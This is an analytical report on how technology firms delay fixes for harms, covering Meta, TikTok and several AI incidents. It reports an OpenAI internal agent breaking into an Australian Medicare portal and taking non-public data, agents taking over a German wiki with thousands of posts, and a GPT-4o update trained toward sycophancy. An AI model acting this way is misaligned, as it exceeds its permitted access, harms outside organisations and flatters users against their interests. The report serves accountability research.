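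In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, Lazarus (2025) interviewed Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's efforts against bad advertisers. Leathern thought the company could simply drop the agencies whose clients broke the rules most often. He also argued that scams threaten Meta's own business, because people who stop trusting ads respond less to all of them. If he is right, stricter enforcement would have served Meta's long-term commercial interest, and its caution protected revenue for the next few quarters at the expense of later years.

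### Extra review for prominent accounts

When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of the protected Chinese accounts, the ad kept running until a person had looked at it, which could take days. Meta gave a similar privilege to many politicians, celebrities and business partners through a programme called cross-check.

Normally, Meta acts on a post once a reviewer or an automated system finds that it breaks the rules. If the author was on a cross-check list, the post stayed up during as many as four further reviews. If any reviewer found the post acceptable, the process ended and the post remained. This favours the author even if every reviewer is careful. If each of four reviewers independently had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing a violating post, the post would have a 34 per cent chance of staying up.

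The reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. The longest wait was 222 days. Meta told the Oversight Board that content gets most of its views soon after it is posted. Meta therefore removed many posts after most of their audience had seen them. Meta did rank the queue by harm, putting hate speech ahead of spam, for example, and said the longest waits were for low-severity posts.

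But harm didn't determine who got onto the lists. Meta considered, among other things, how much an advertiser spent and how senior an executive would have to get involved if it removed a post by mistake. The second criterion measures trouble for the company almost directly. The Board concluded that the programme was "more directly structured to satisfy business concerns" than to advance human rights, which Meta had said it did.

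In one case, the footballer Neymar posted a video showing intimate images of another person without their consent. The video stayed online for more than a day and got 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog of reviews.

There is a reasonable case for some extra review, because between 30 and 90 per cent of the posts from listed accounts, depending on the period, were found acceptable on a second look. Immediate removal would often have removed posts that broke no rule. Ordinary users needed this protection too. Meta had begun to select some of their posts for extra review, and reviewers cleared 70 to 80 per cent of those they checked. But reviewers had to deal with listed accounts first. If nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty, even though the post was probably harmless.

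Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five, and said it would study one. It promised to clear the backlog and, where possible, to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed to protect human rights. It said it was already removing some extremely severe content while reviews were pending.

Meta refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received while they waited, the figure that would best show the harm done by the delay. The Board had also asked Meta to keep business considerations out of decisions on posts that matter for human rights. Meta promised better safeguards against bias but replied that business considerations "will always be inherent" to its activities.

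### TikTok's court records

Most of what is known about TikTok's triage comes from lawsuits by American states. Kentucky redacted parts of its complaint improperly, and a radio station could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) examines that text.

TikTok usually screened videos with AI first and sent them to human moderators only if they passed a certain number of views. This makes virality a condition for human review, whereas at Meta it is one of three factors. The rule saves a lot of work, since most videos reach few people, and it isn't obviously commercial. But it lets harmful videos spread before a person checks them. TikTok's own research found self-harm videos that had more than 75,000 views before the company removed them.

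TikTok also estimated its "leakage", the share of prohibited content that its moderators failed to remove. The rate was 33.33 per cent for sexual solicitation of minors and 39.13 per cent for physical abuse of minors. These rates may come from small samples (9 cases out of 23 make 39.13 per cent), so they are probably less exact than they look. Staff called the company's moderation figures "largely misleading" because these left out the content that TikTok missed, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

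TikTok's tool prompting teenagers to stop after 60 minutes a day gives clearer evidence of motive. In tests, it reduced their average daily use from 108.5 minutes to about 107. TikTok released it anyway and judged its success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company.

#### Livestreams

The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Notice of Filing of Less-Redacted, Public Complaint* (2025) concerns TikTok LIVE, where viewers send virtual gifts to livestream hosts. TikTok keeps about half of the money. An internal investigation found that 112,000 users aged 13 to 15 had hosted livestreams in January 2022, although the minimum age was 16. It also found that people were performing sexual acts in return for gifts, and that these streams did well on most of the company's measures of success. TikTok's recommendation system therefore promoted them without anyone at the company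 having to decide that the revenue mattered more than the harm.

In April 2022, Forbes reported that adults were paying teenagers to undress on TikTok LIVE. The next month, according to the complaint, TikTok assessed how "valuable" its underage hosts were before deciding whether to raise the minimum age. It counted 384,833 hosts aged 16 or 17, and raised the minimum age to 18 six months later.

Utah's lawyers attribute the delay to profit, and an assessment of the hosts' value suggests that money was a consideration. Technical limits may also have contributed to TikTok's failure to protect children on LIVE. In June 2021, a senior employee wrote that the company could not restrict particular livestreams by age, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025). But the same employee suggested that TikTok consider blocking 13- to 15-year-olds from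 LIVE altogether until it had better controls. The state believes TikTok never did this.

TikTok accused the state of quoting selectively from old documents and so distorting its record on safety, as Legal Reader reported.

#### Politicians first

In 2026, a BBC investigation republished by MyJoyOnline reported that TikTok had told staff to prioritize several cases involving politicians over reports of harmful posts featuring children. An employee who showed the BBC the company's internal dashboards said the aim was to "maintain a strong relationship" with political figures and so avoid regulation or bans. This resembles Meta's cross-check, except that TikTok handled powerful people's cases sooner, while at Meta their posts stayed up longer.

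Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, described a confidential document that Bloomberg had obtained. In 2021, TikTok changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but it kept 10 per cent of American users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. Companies often test changes this way, and a comparison group can show whether a safety measure works. But according to Bloomberg, TikTok wanted to know whether the safer version made people use the app less. Because the fix was ready, neither engineering time nor poor reproducibility can explain the delay.

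Staff can also disagree about severity itself. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes other court records in which an executive complained of arguing for months about a fix with "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough". Those people may have been protecting revenue, or they may honestly have thought the harm was minor.

### How to read leaked documents

Meta and TikTok both complain that their critics chose the documents selectively, and they must be partly right. Utah's lawyers quoted the passages that helped their case, and Reuters worked from the documents it could get. The companies could answer by publishing the rest, but TikTok fought to keep large parts of 28 of the Utah complaint's 176 paragraphs secret. A judge allowed 10 to stay redacted, Tonkawa News reported. The public version still blacks out TikTok's earnings from LIVE, so readers can't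 compare what the company stood to lose with the harm it was allowing.

An authentic document can prove that staff knew about a problem on a certain date, or that they had estimated the cost of a repair. But documents that became public through leaks and lawsuits can't show how often a company put preventing harm ahead of revenue, because those decisions are less likely to come out. If Meta removed a profitable type of ad because it hurt people, nobody would have much reason to leak the memo or sue over it.

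A document's purpose also affects what its writers emphasize. A finance team writes about revenue because that is its job, and a safety team that wants a bigger budget has reason to make the danger sound urgent. People may also make decisions in conversations that nobody writes down. Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had said about the China team or why Meta's leaders cancelled a planned announcement that the company would verify all advertisers.

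### Ethics staff and product launches

Internal documents tend to come out through scandals, while interviews can also describe routine work. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. These interviews are also closer to the work of AI developers than Meta's advertising records are.

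The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but they lacked authority. Product teams were working towards launch dates and were likely to leave a problem unfixed if addressing it would delay a launch or take too long. Companies also rewarded staff for measurable results, and it is harder for an ethics specialist to count the people a fix saved from harm than for an engineer to show that a new feature increased use by 2 per cent.

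Frequent reorganisations made this worse. Ethics staff relied on knowing whom to ask and on the goodwill of particular managers, and they could lose both in a reorganisation. They might then have to raise a warning about a product all over again with a manager who had never heard of it.

As a result, raising a problem depended on people willing to risk their standing at work, and Ali and colleagues found that this risk was greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. They may be the first to notice that a model treats their own group badly. If they keep quiet, the failure never gets a severity rating.

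People can defer a repair without weighing revenue against harm and choosing revenue. The launch date has a commercial purpose, but they may think only about the date. An internal search for documents that mention lost revenue would therefore miss most of these decisions.

The sample was small and probably unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated people may have been unable to talk.

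### From platforms to AI developers

Meta's advertising records are an imperfect guide to how AI companies treat their models' failures, even though Meta also develops AI and its internal chatbot rules have leaked. Advertising and chatbots earn money differently. Scammers pay Meta more as their ads reach more people, while a fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot may pay only a subscription. At $20 a month, an AI company would need about 29 million such subscribers to earn the $7 billion a year that Meta made from its clearest scam ads. The company might ignore the fraudster's victims because they cost it nothing, but it has much less reason to protect the fraudster as a customer than Meta has to protect a scam advertiser.

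TikTok's records are a closer match for failures that keep people using a product. A chatbot that flatters its users or encourages them to depend on it may raise the same measures of success that the harmful livestreams did. An AI company that tests a less flattering model would probably also measure whether people use it less, and would then have to decide, as TikTok did, what to do with the result.

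Deleting an ad is also a simpler repair than retraining a model. Meta can delete an ad in seconds without affecting any other, so a month's delay suggests neglect unless Meta has a good reason for it. The same delay in retraining a model is weaker evidence of neglect.

Finally, posts are visible to people other than their author. The air force recruiter's friends could see the fraud on her account and report it, though Meta was slow to respond. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who may not know that it is wrong. A triage system that looked for viral content would miss the same dosing error repeated in 10,000 separate conversations.

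## How AI companies handled particular failures

Few of AI developers' internal records are public, so outsiders know less about how these companies rank their failures than about how Meta handled scam advertising. For some failures, though, letters, company statements and regulators' notices show roughly when the company first knew, who was harmed, what made it act, how long it took and what the fix cost.

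A company can often stop a harm within hours by switching off a feature or returning to an older version, but it may then need months to repair the feature. Because repairs can be hard, a delay in stopping the harm is better evidence of neglect than a delay in repairing the feature.

### Two image generators in early 2024

In early February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot started making images of people. Google had tuned it to show a range of ethnicities, so that a request for football players wouldn't always produce players who looked alike. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company hadn't allowed for requests where such a range made no sense. For example, Gemini put people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. It had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

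Gemini's images went viral in the week of 19 February. Google stopped Gemini from making any images of people that Thursday, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Raghavan, a senior vice president, called the images "embarrassing and wrong". They insulted some people and may have misled a few about history, but there is no sign that they injured anyone.

Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 5.4 per cent of its market value in the days after the pause, while the S&P 500 index fell by 0.3 per cent. The difference of 5.1 percentage points is worth about $92 billion, but a few days of share prices can't show how much of that was due to Gemini. The fall came too late to have prompted the pause, though it may have made Google more careful about bringing the feature back.

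Google planned to restore Gemini's images of people within a few weeks but took 188 days. On 28 August 2024 (Axios, *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people*, 2024), the company said that paying subscribers would get them back first, in English. The new version did not support images of children or realistic images of identifiable people. During those 188 days, Google lacked a feature that its competitors offered because of a failure that had done little measurable harm.

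That winter, a Microsoft engineer complained about the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which ran on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, his letter to the company's board, Jones (2024) wrote that he had found a way around some of the model's safeguards in early December 2023. Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI, which he did. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete the LinkedIn letter and never explained why.

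In January 2024, explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. The people who made them allegedly belonged to a group that shared ways to get around the safeguards on AI tools such as Microsoft's. Microsoft then blocked such pornographic fakes, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*.

Jones kept testing the tool. In an internal post on 14 February, which colleagues viewed more than 70,000 times, he described typing only "car accident" and getting a picture of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car. The tool also produced images of teenagers with assault rifles, a problem he said he had reported before. On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

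By 8 March, Copilot Designer was refusing to draw the teenagers with rifles and blocking several other prompts that had produced disturbing images, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft made this change within two days of the letters, though Jones had been asking for it since at least mid-February. The change was crude, and the tool still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. But nothing suggests the change would have been harder to make in February.

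A more thorough fix may also have been available. Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already had safeguards against many of these problems (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*).

Poor organisation may have caused some of the delay. Jones wrote that employees reported AI problems to an email address that reached five people, and that they got no tracking number. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office behind the address did not forward problems to the product's team. Jones pointed out that Microsoft ran a far better system for security flaws. The company replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him. But Jones had also met the product's managers in person, so they had heard his complaints.

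Google and Microsoft were dealing with offensive images from their products in the same few weeks. Google switched off the whole category of images within days, while Microsoft kept its tool running and blocked particular prompts after three months of warnings. The sexualised images of women from Microsoft's tool seem at least as harmful as Gemini's images of soldiers, but far fewer people had seen them. This is what one would expect if companies respond more to embarrassment than to harm.

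This is only one pair of cases, however, and they differ in more than publicity. Anyone could reproduce Gemini's mistakes with a simple request about history, while Copilot Designer produced its worst images only some of the time. Most of the Microsoft timeline comes from Jones, and the company has not published its own.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

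OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers to prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

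Before release, the update went through several kinds of checks:

- automated tests of its skills and behaviour, which mostly looked good
- safety tests that could block a release, which dealt mainly with malicious users and with questions on topics such as suicide and health
- an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it
- conversations with expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off

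OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass, although staff had been discussing the problem for some time. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more worried about a change in tone. The company trusted its favourable numbers over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An A/B test is a poor way to find this kind of harm. It measures whether users are pleased, which is also what keeps them subscribing, so it counts a failure that pleases them as a success. It can also miss rare harms. Suppose an update pushes one user in 100,000 into a crisis. In a test of 10,000 people, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody has a crisis, and the participants may well enjoy the compliments. If 500 million people then use the update, it will cause 5,000 crises.

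OpenAI acted quickly after releasing the update. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The repair was unusually easy because the old version still existed. OpenAI withdrew the update even though it had done well in the company's own test, so it did not simply keep whatever users liked. But by then enough users were complaining that keeping the update might have hurt the company more than withdrawing it.

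OpenAI also changed its launch rules, promising to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations with each update. Before this, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered attacks and misuse, as the security scales do.

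#### Users in crisis

The problem continued after OpenAI undid the update. Journalists soon described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, in some cases since before April. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) compares OpenAI's statements with its actions. It followed an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about users who had "spiralled" after long conversations with the chatbot.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the GPT-4o update that users criticised for flattery, so he had been using an earlier version. OpenAI restored that version as the safe one when it withdrew the update. If his parents are right, the restored version already had a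 more serious fault than flattery.

That fault would also have been harder to repair. OpenAI had no older version that it knew was safe to return to, and the worst conversations, such as Raine's, were private and not the kind that users post screenshots of as a joke.

### Chatbots and minors

Meta's own rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries a Reuters investigation. The rules were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist.

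Reuters sent Meta questions about the document in early August 2025, and in less than two weeks the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children. Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), published on 14 August, mentions the change, so Meta must have made it slightly before publication, when it knew the article was coming. Markey (2025), an American senator, later wrote instead that Meta changed the rules only when the article made them public.

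Meta had received warnings before then. In September 2023, Markey had asked the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. Common Dreams reported that the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action had warned about the risk to children four months before the Reuters article. Both could have raised their concerns without seeing Meta's rules. Meta could tell from the rules themselves what they allowed, even without a warning.

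Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, called the passages "erroneous" and inconsistent with company policy. They look more like a considered judgement than a slip, because somebody had written worked examples, including a compliment that a chatbot might give a shirtless eight-year-old, and had prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable.

Deleting a paragraph takes almost no work, so engineering difficulty can't explain why the passages lasted until August. Changing the chatbots' behaviour takes longer, and Stone admitted that Meta had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta also didn't revise other passages that Reuters had asked about. The published parts of the document don't explain why anyone wanted to permit romantic talk with children. Meta might have hoped that more permissive chatbots would hold users' attention, but these rules, unlike its records on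 scam advertising, don't mention revenue.

The new rules on minors would not have helped everyone at risk. PC Gamer described the death of a cognitively impaired adult who fell while hurrying to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had flirted with him and given him a false address.

Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, took much longer to act, and its remedy went much further. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with one of the company's characters. His mother sued the company that October. Character.AI announced new protections for minors around the same time and later introduced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations by 25 November, 13 months after the lawsuit and 21 months after Setzer's death.

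The company made a commercial sacrifice by giving up much of what it offered its youngest users, and it did so after several families had sued and regulators had begun asking questions. Its earlier measures may also have been honest attempts at a milder remedy. A company that thinks it can make a product safe for teenagers has a reason to try that before banning them, although teenagers remain exposed in the meantime.

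Futurism reported in October 2026 that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. In December the company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform. The cause of the bankruptcy isn't clear from these facts, but the price illustrates Shavell's point about injurers with limited assets. Families who still had claims would have had to share a small sum with the company's other creditors.

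### Grok's images of real people

In the last week of 2025, users of the social network X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Some of the images seemed to show children. The people pictured were third parties who had not consented and may never have used Grok.

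Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Sky News' *Ofcom welcomes Grok sexualised image restrictions and says investigation 'ongoing'* (2026) reported that X first let only paying subscribers make and edit images. This would have reduced the number of people who could make sexualised images, and abusers who paid by card are easier to trace. But X was still selling the ability to make them, and the harm to a woman whose picture was altered is the same whether or not the abuser subscribes.

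By the morning of 15 January, ten days after Ofcom made contact, X had announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted reports that the change covered the answers Grok posted publicly on X but not the separate Grok assistant, and that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make pictures of real people in swimwear that morning.

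If the reports are accurate, X first addressed the publicly visible part of the failure. This makes sense because a public post humiliates its victim in front of more people. Public posts also embarrass the company most and are the part that British law covers. Ofcom could investigate images that users shared on X, but the law gave it no power over the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service. Whether the company could be penalized for an image therefore depended on which of its products had made it.

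The restrictions did not fully work. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit images on the platform of xAI, Grok's developer.

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in mid-October, nine months after it began, with no decision on the illegal images. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age. X corrected this fault, which had little to do with the scandal, immediately at the regulator's request.

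### An agent's breach of a government portal

The victim of a failure can be an organisation that has never dealt with the company. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and took public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

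| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare. | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability. | 88 |
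| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. | 92 |

For the first 54 days, the problem was mostly that the breach went unnoticed. OpenAI found it by searching back through what it described as billions of runs in which it had trained or tested agents. It deserves some credit for this search, since Services Australia apparently hadn't noticed the intruder and the breach might otherwise never have been discovered.

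OpenAI's delay over the next 29 days is harder to excuse. It now knew that a government server would carry out a stranger's instructions without a password. It couldn't repair the server, so the most useful thing it could do was tell the owner. Until it did, anyone else who found the weakness could have used it. Checking what the agent had done may have taken some of that time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. When it did send a warning, it wrote to an address for tip-offs from the public and described a "security vulnerability".

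OpenAI sent that email five days after outside researchers exposed a different incident, in which its agents had taken over a German programming wiki. The released correspondence doesn't show whether the exposure prompted the email or the company was about to send it anyway.

The direct harm seems to have been small. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent was not believed to have reached personal information. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the agent may have affected three other government systems. Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed the company had taken so long to disclose the breach.

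The delay probably harmed OpenAI more than the breach would have. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported Albanese's criticism of OpenAI's response, and the affair has strengthened the Australian government's case for a law on AI safety in 2027. A company that thought only of its long-term interests might well have sent the email in August. Commercial motives can explain why a company keeps quiet, but a company acting on them can still misjudge the risk of being found out.

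### Costly fixes without a scandal

Some companies have made their models less capable to prevent harm before any scandal occurred. When the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, it said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Customers who wanted help with legitimate security work presumably got a slightly worse product, while the benefit went mainly to strangers who might otherwise have been attacked.

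Moonshot published the model's weights two weeks later. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or add a filter to every copy, so the company could act only before release.

Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the new model's gain in hacking ability. Its previous model had scored 33 per cent on the same test. The new model improved on that by 48 points, and would have improved by 57.5 without the removal. Moonshot also made the removal public, which may have helped its reputation with governments and business customers. But a company that cared only about selling the strongest model would have left the material in.

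Anthropic took a comparable step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological and similar weapons. It had not established that the model was capable enough to need them under its own policy. The safeguards include classifiers, which are separate models that read questions and answers and block dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that an earlier version increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 per cent and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests.

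In the earlier formula, the computing is part of the cost of the fix (C), and the revenue from any customers who leave because of the refusals is part of the revenue given up (G). Nobody had reported a weapon made with Claude, so public outrage can't explain the decision. But Anthropic had publicly promised such safeguards for sufficiently capable models, and breaking the promise would have damaged its reputation for safety, which is part of what it sells.

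Both examples concern misuse that could hurt many people at once. It is much harder to find a developer that gave up revenue to fix a common, undramatic failure that nobody was complaining about. Companies may rarely do this, but outsiders would seldom hear about it if they did.

### Which cases become public

Product cases have the same bias as leaked documents, since quiet repairs seldom leave the public records that scandals do. The well-known cases therefore probably make companies look slower than they are.

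The distortion can be large. Suppose a company finds 1,000 harmful failures, fixes 900 promptly and neglects 100. If 1 per cent of the promptly fixed failures and 30 per cent of the neglected ones become public, outsiders will learn of nine prompt repairs and 30 cases of neglect. They will conclude that the company neglects 77 per cent of the harmful failures it finds, when the real figure is 10 per cent.

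In the same example, 70 of the 100 neglected failures also never come to light. These probably include harms that are spread thinly or hard to trace, such as those from a chatbot's errors about drug doses, which companies have the least commercial reason to fix. So public cases overstate how often companies are slow, but may also miss the kind of slowness that does the most harm.

Companies influence which failures outsiders hear about. OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had taken over the German wiki and did not announce it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI explained that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) reported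 that two members of Congress had already written to ask whether the company knew of other such cases, and that one of them said it had refused to answer. Another example of a known problem may teach engineers little, but the number of examples matters to anyone judging how common the problem is.

Openness can also make a careful company look worse. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, collects cases of misbehaving AI agents. Of the 24 cases taken from public sources, 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes with its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what developers publish, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other developers' agents don't misbehave at all. Two more cases came from companies that shared them on condition of anonymity, so at least some developers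 keep records that they would rather not publish under their own names.

The table below compares the cases. If nobody has published when a company first learned of a failure, the table gives the latest date by which the company must have known.

| Case | Company knew by | Who was harmed or at risk | What prompted action | Time to act | Cost of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's images of people | Week of 19 February 2024 | People whom the images insulted or misled | Viral posts | Days to pause, 188 days to start restoring | Six months without the feature |
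| Copilot Designer | December 2023 | Women, children and people in faked images | Letters to the board and a regulator | Three months for partial blocks | Probably small |
| GPT-4o update | 27 April 2025, with testers uneasy before launch | Users, especially those in distress | User feedback and internal signals | Four days from first release to start of rollback | Loss of an update that test users liked |
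| Meta's chatbot rules | Approval of the rules, before August 2025 | Minors | Questions from Reuters | Under two weeks after the questions | Very small for the change in wording |
| Character.AI | October 2024 | Minors | Lawsuits and regulators' questions | 13 months to end open-ended chats | Much of its service to minors |
| Grok's images of real people | 5 January 2026 | People in the images, including children | Political pressure and regulators | Ten days to announce restrictions, which worked only partly | Some use of image tools |
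| Medicare portal | 12 August 2026 | An Australian government agency | OpenAI's own review, perhaps also publicity about the wiki | 29 days to notify the agency | An email and an investigation |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Before release in October 2026 | Potential victims of cyberattacks | No known outside pressure | Before release | 9.5 points on a hacking test |
| Claude Opus 4 | Before release in May 2025 | Potential victims of weapons | The company's own policy | Before release | More computing and some wrongly refused requests |

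## What incident databases show about harm and company response

A few well-known cases can't show which harms are common or how often companies respond to them. Incident databases hold thousands of events, so researchers can count the harms and company responses they record. But most of these events come from news coverage, so the databases share some of the bias of the well-known cases.

### How events enter the databases

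Anyone can submit a news report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the event qualifies. They accept alleged harms to people, property or the environment that involve an AI system, as well as near misses, such as a self-driving car that runs a red light without hitting anyone.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that a handful of contributors had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted one. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it got, let alone how serious it was.

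The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also relies on people to submit and review events. Its editors define an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public". A failure that a company finds and quietly repairs can't qualify, and harm that builds up over years probably won't either.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI incidents and hazards, largely automatically. Hazards are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The monitor added about 330 reports a month in one recent year, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

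Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined all three sources, merged duplicates, and removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, with 2,872 from the two hand-edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD's monitor.

Incidents are classified later, and often incompletely. Outside groups add their own classification schemes to the AI Incident Database, such as the MIT tracker's severity ratings. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that one scheme for types of harm covered 214 of more than 750 incidents, and one for technical causes covered 188.

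Some events are also hard to divide into separate incidents. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm helped officials wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm began to affect decisions, and the editors could have counted one incident or one for each family. Chatbot errors raise the same difficulty, because a popular model can repeat a mistake to thousands of people. The hypothetical dosing error that makes five people ill a month might have one database entry or none.

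The entries also usually don't show how hard a failure would have been to repair. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the databases rely mainly on public information. They usually lack sensitive records, such as a model's written reasoning, that could help an investigator find the cause.

### Who gets hurt by generative AI

In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They left out the OECD's monitor because it collects incidents automatically and defines them more broadly. Two researchers recorded up to two harms for each incident, so the counts below add up to more than 499.

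| Type of harm | Count | A common form |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 178 | Impersonation or identity theft (108) |
| Political and economic | 106 | Political manipulation (95) |
| Misinformation | 84 | Spreading false beliefs (68) |
| Societal and cultural | 80 | Swamping editors or recruiters with AI-written submissions (26) |
| Reputational | 80 | Loss of confidence or trust (58) |
| Representation and toxicity | 71 | Toxic content (48) |
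| Psychological | 69 | Sexualised images (46) |
| Financial and business | 62 | Lost money or earnings (52) |
| Privacy and security | 47 | Cyberattacks (11) |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 14 | Erosion of due process (13) |
| Physical | 9 | Death (5) |
| Environmental | 2 | Pollution (1) |

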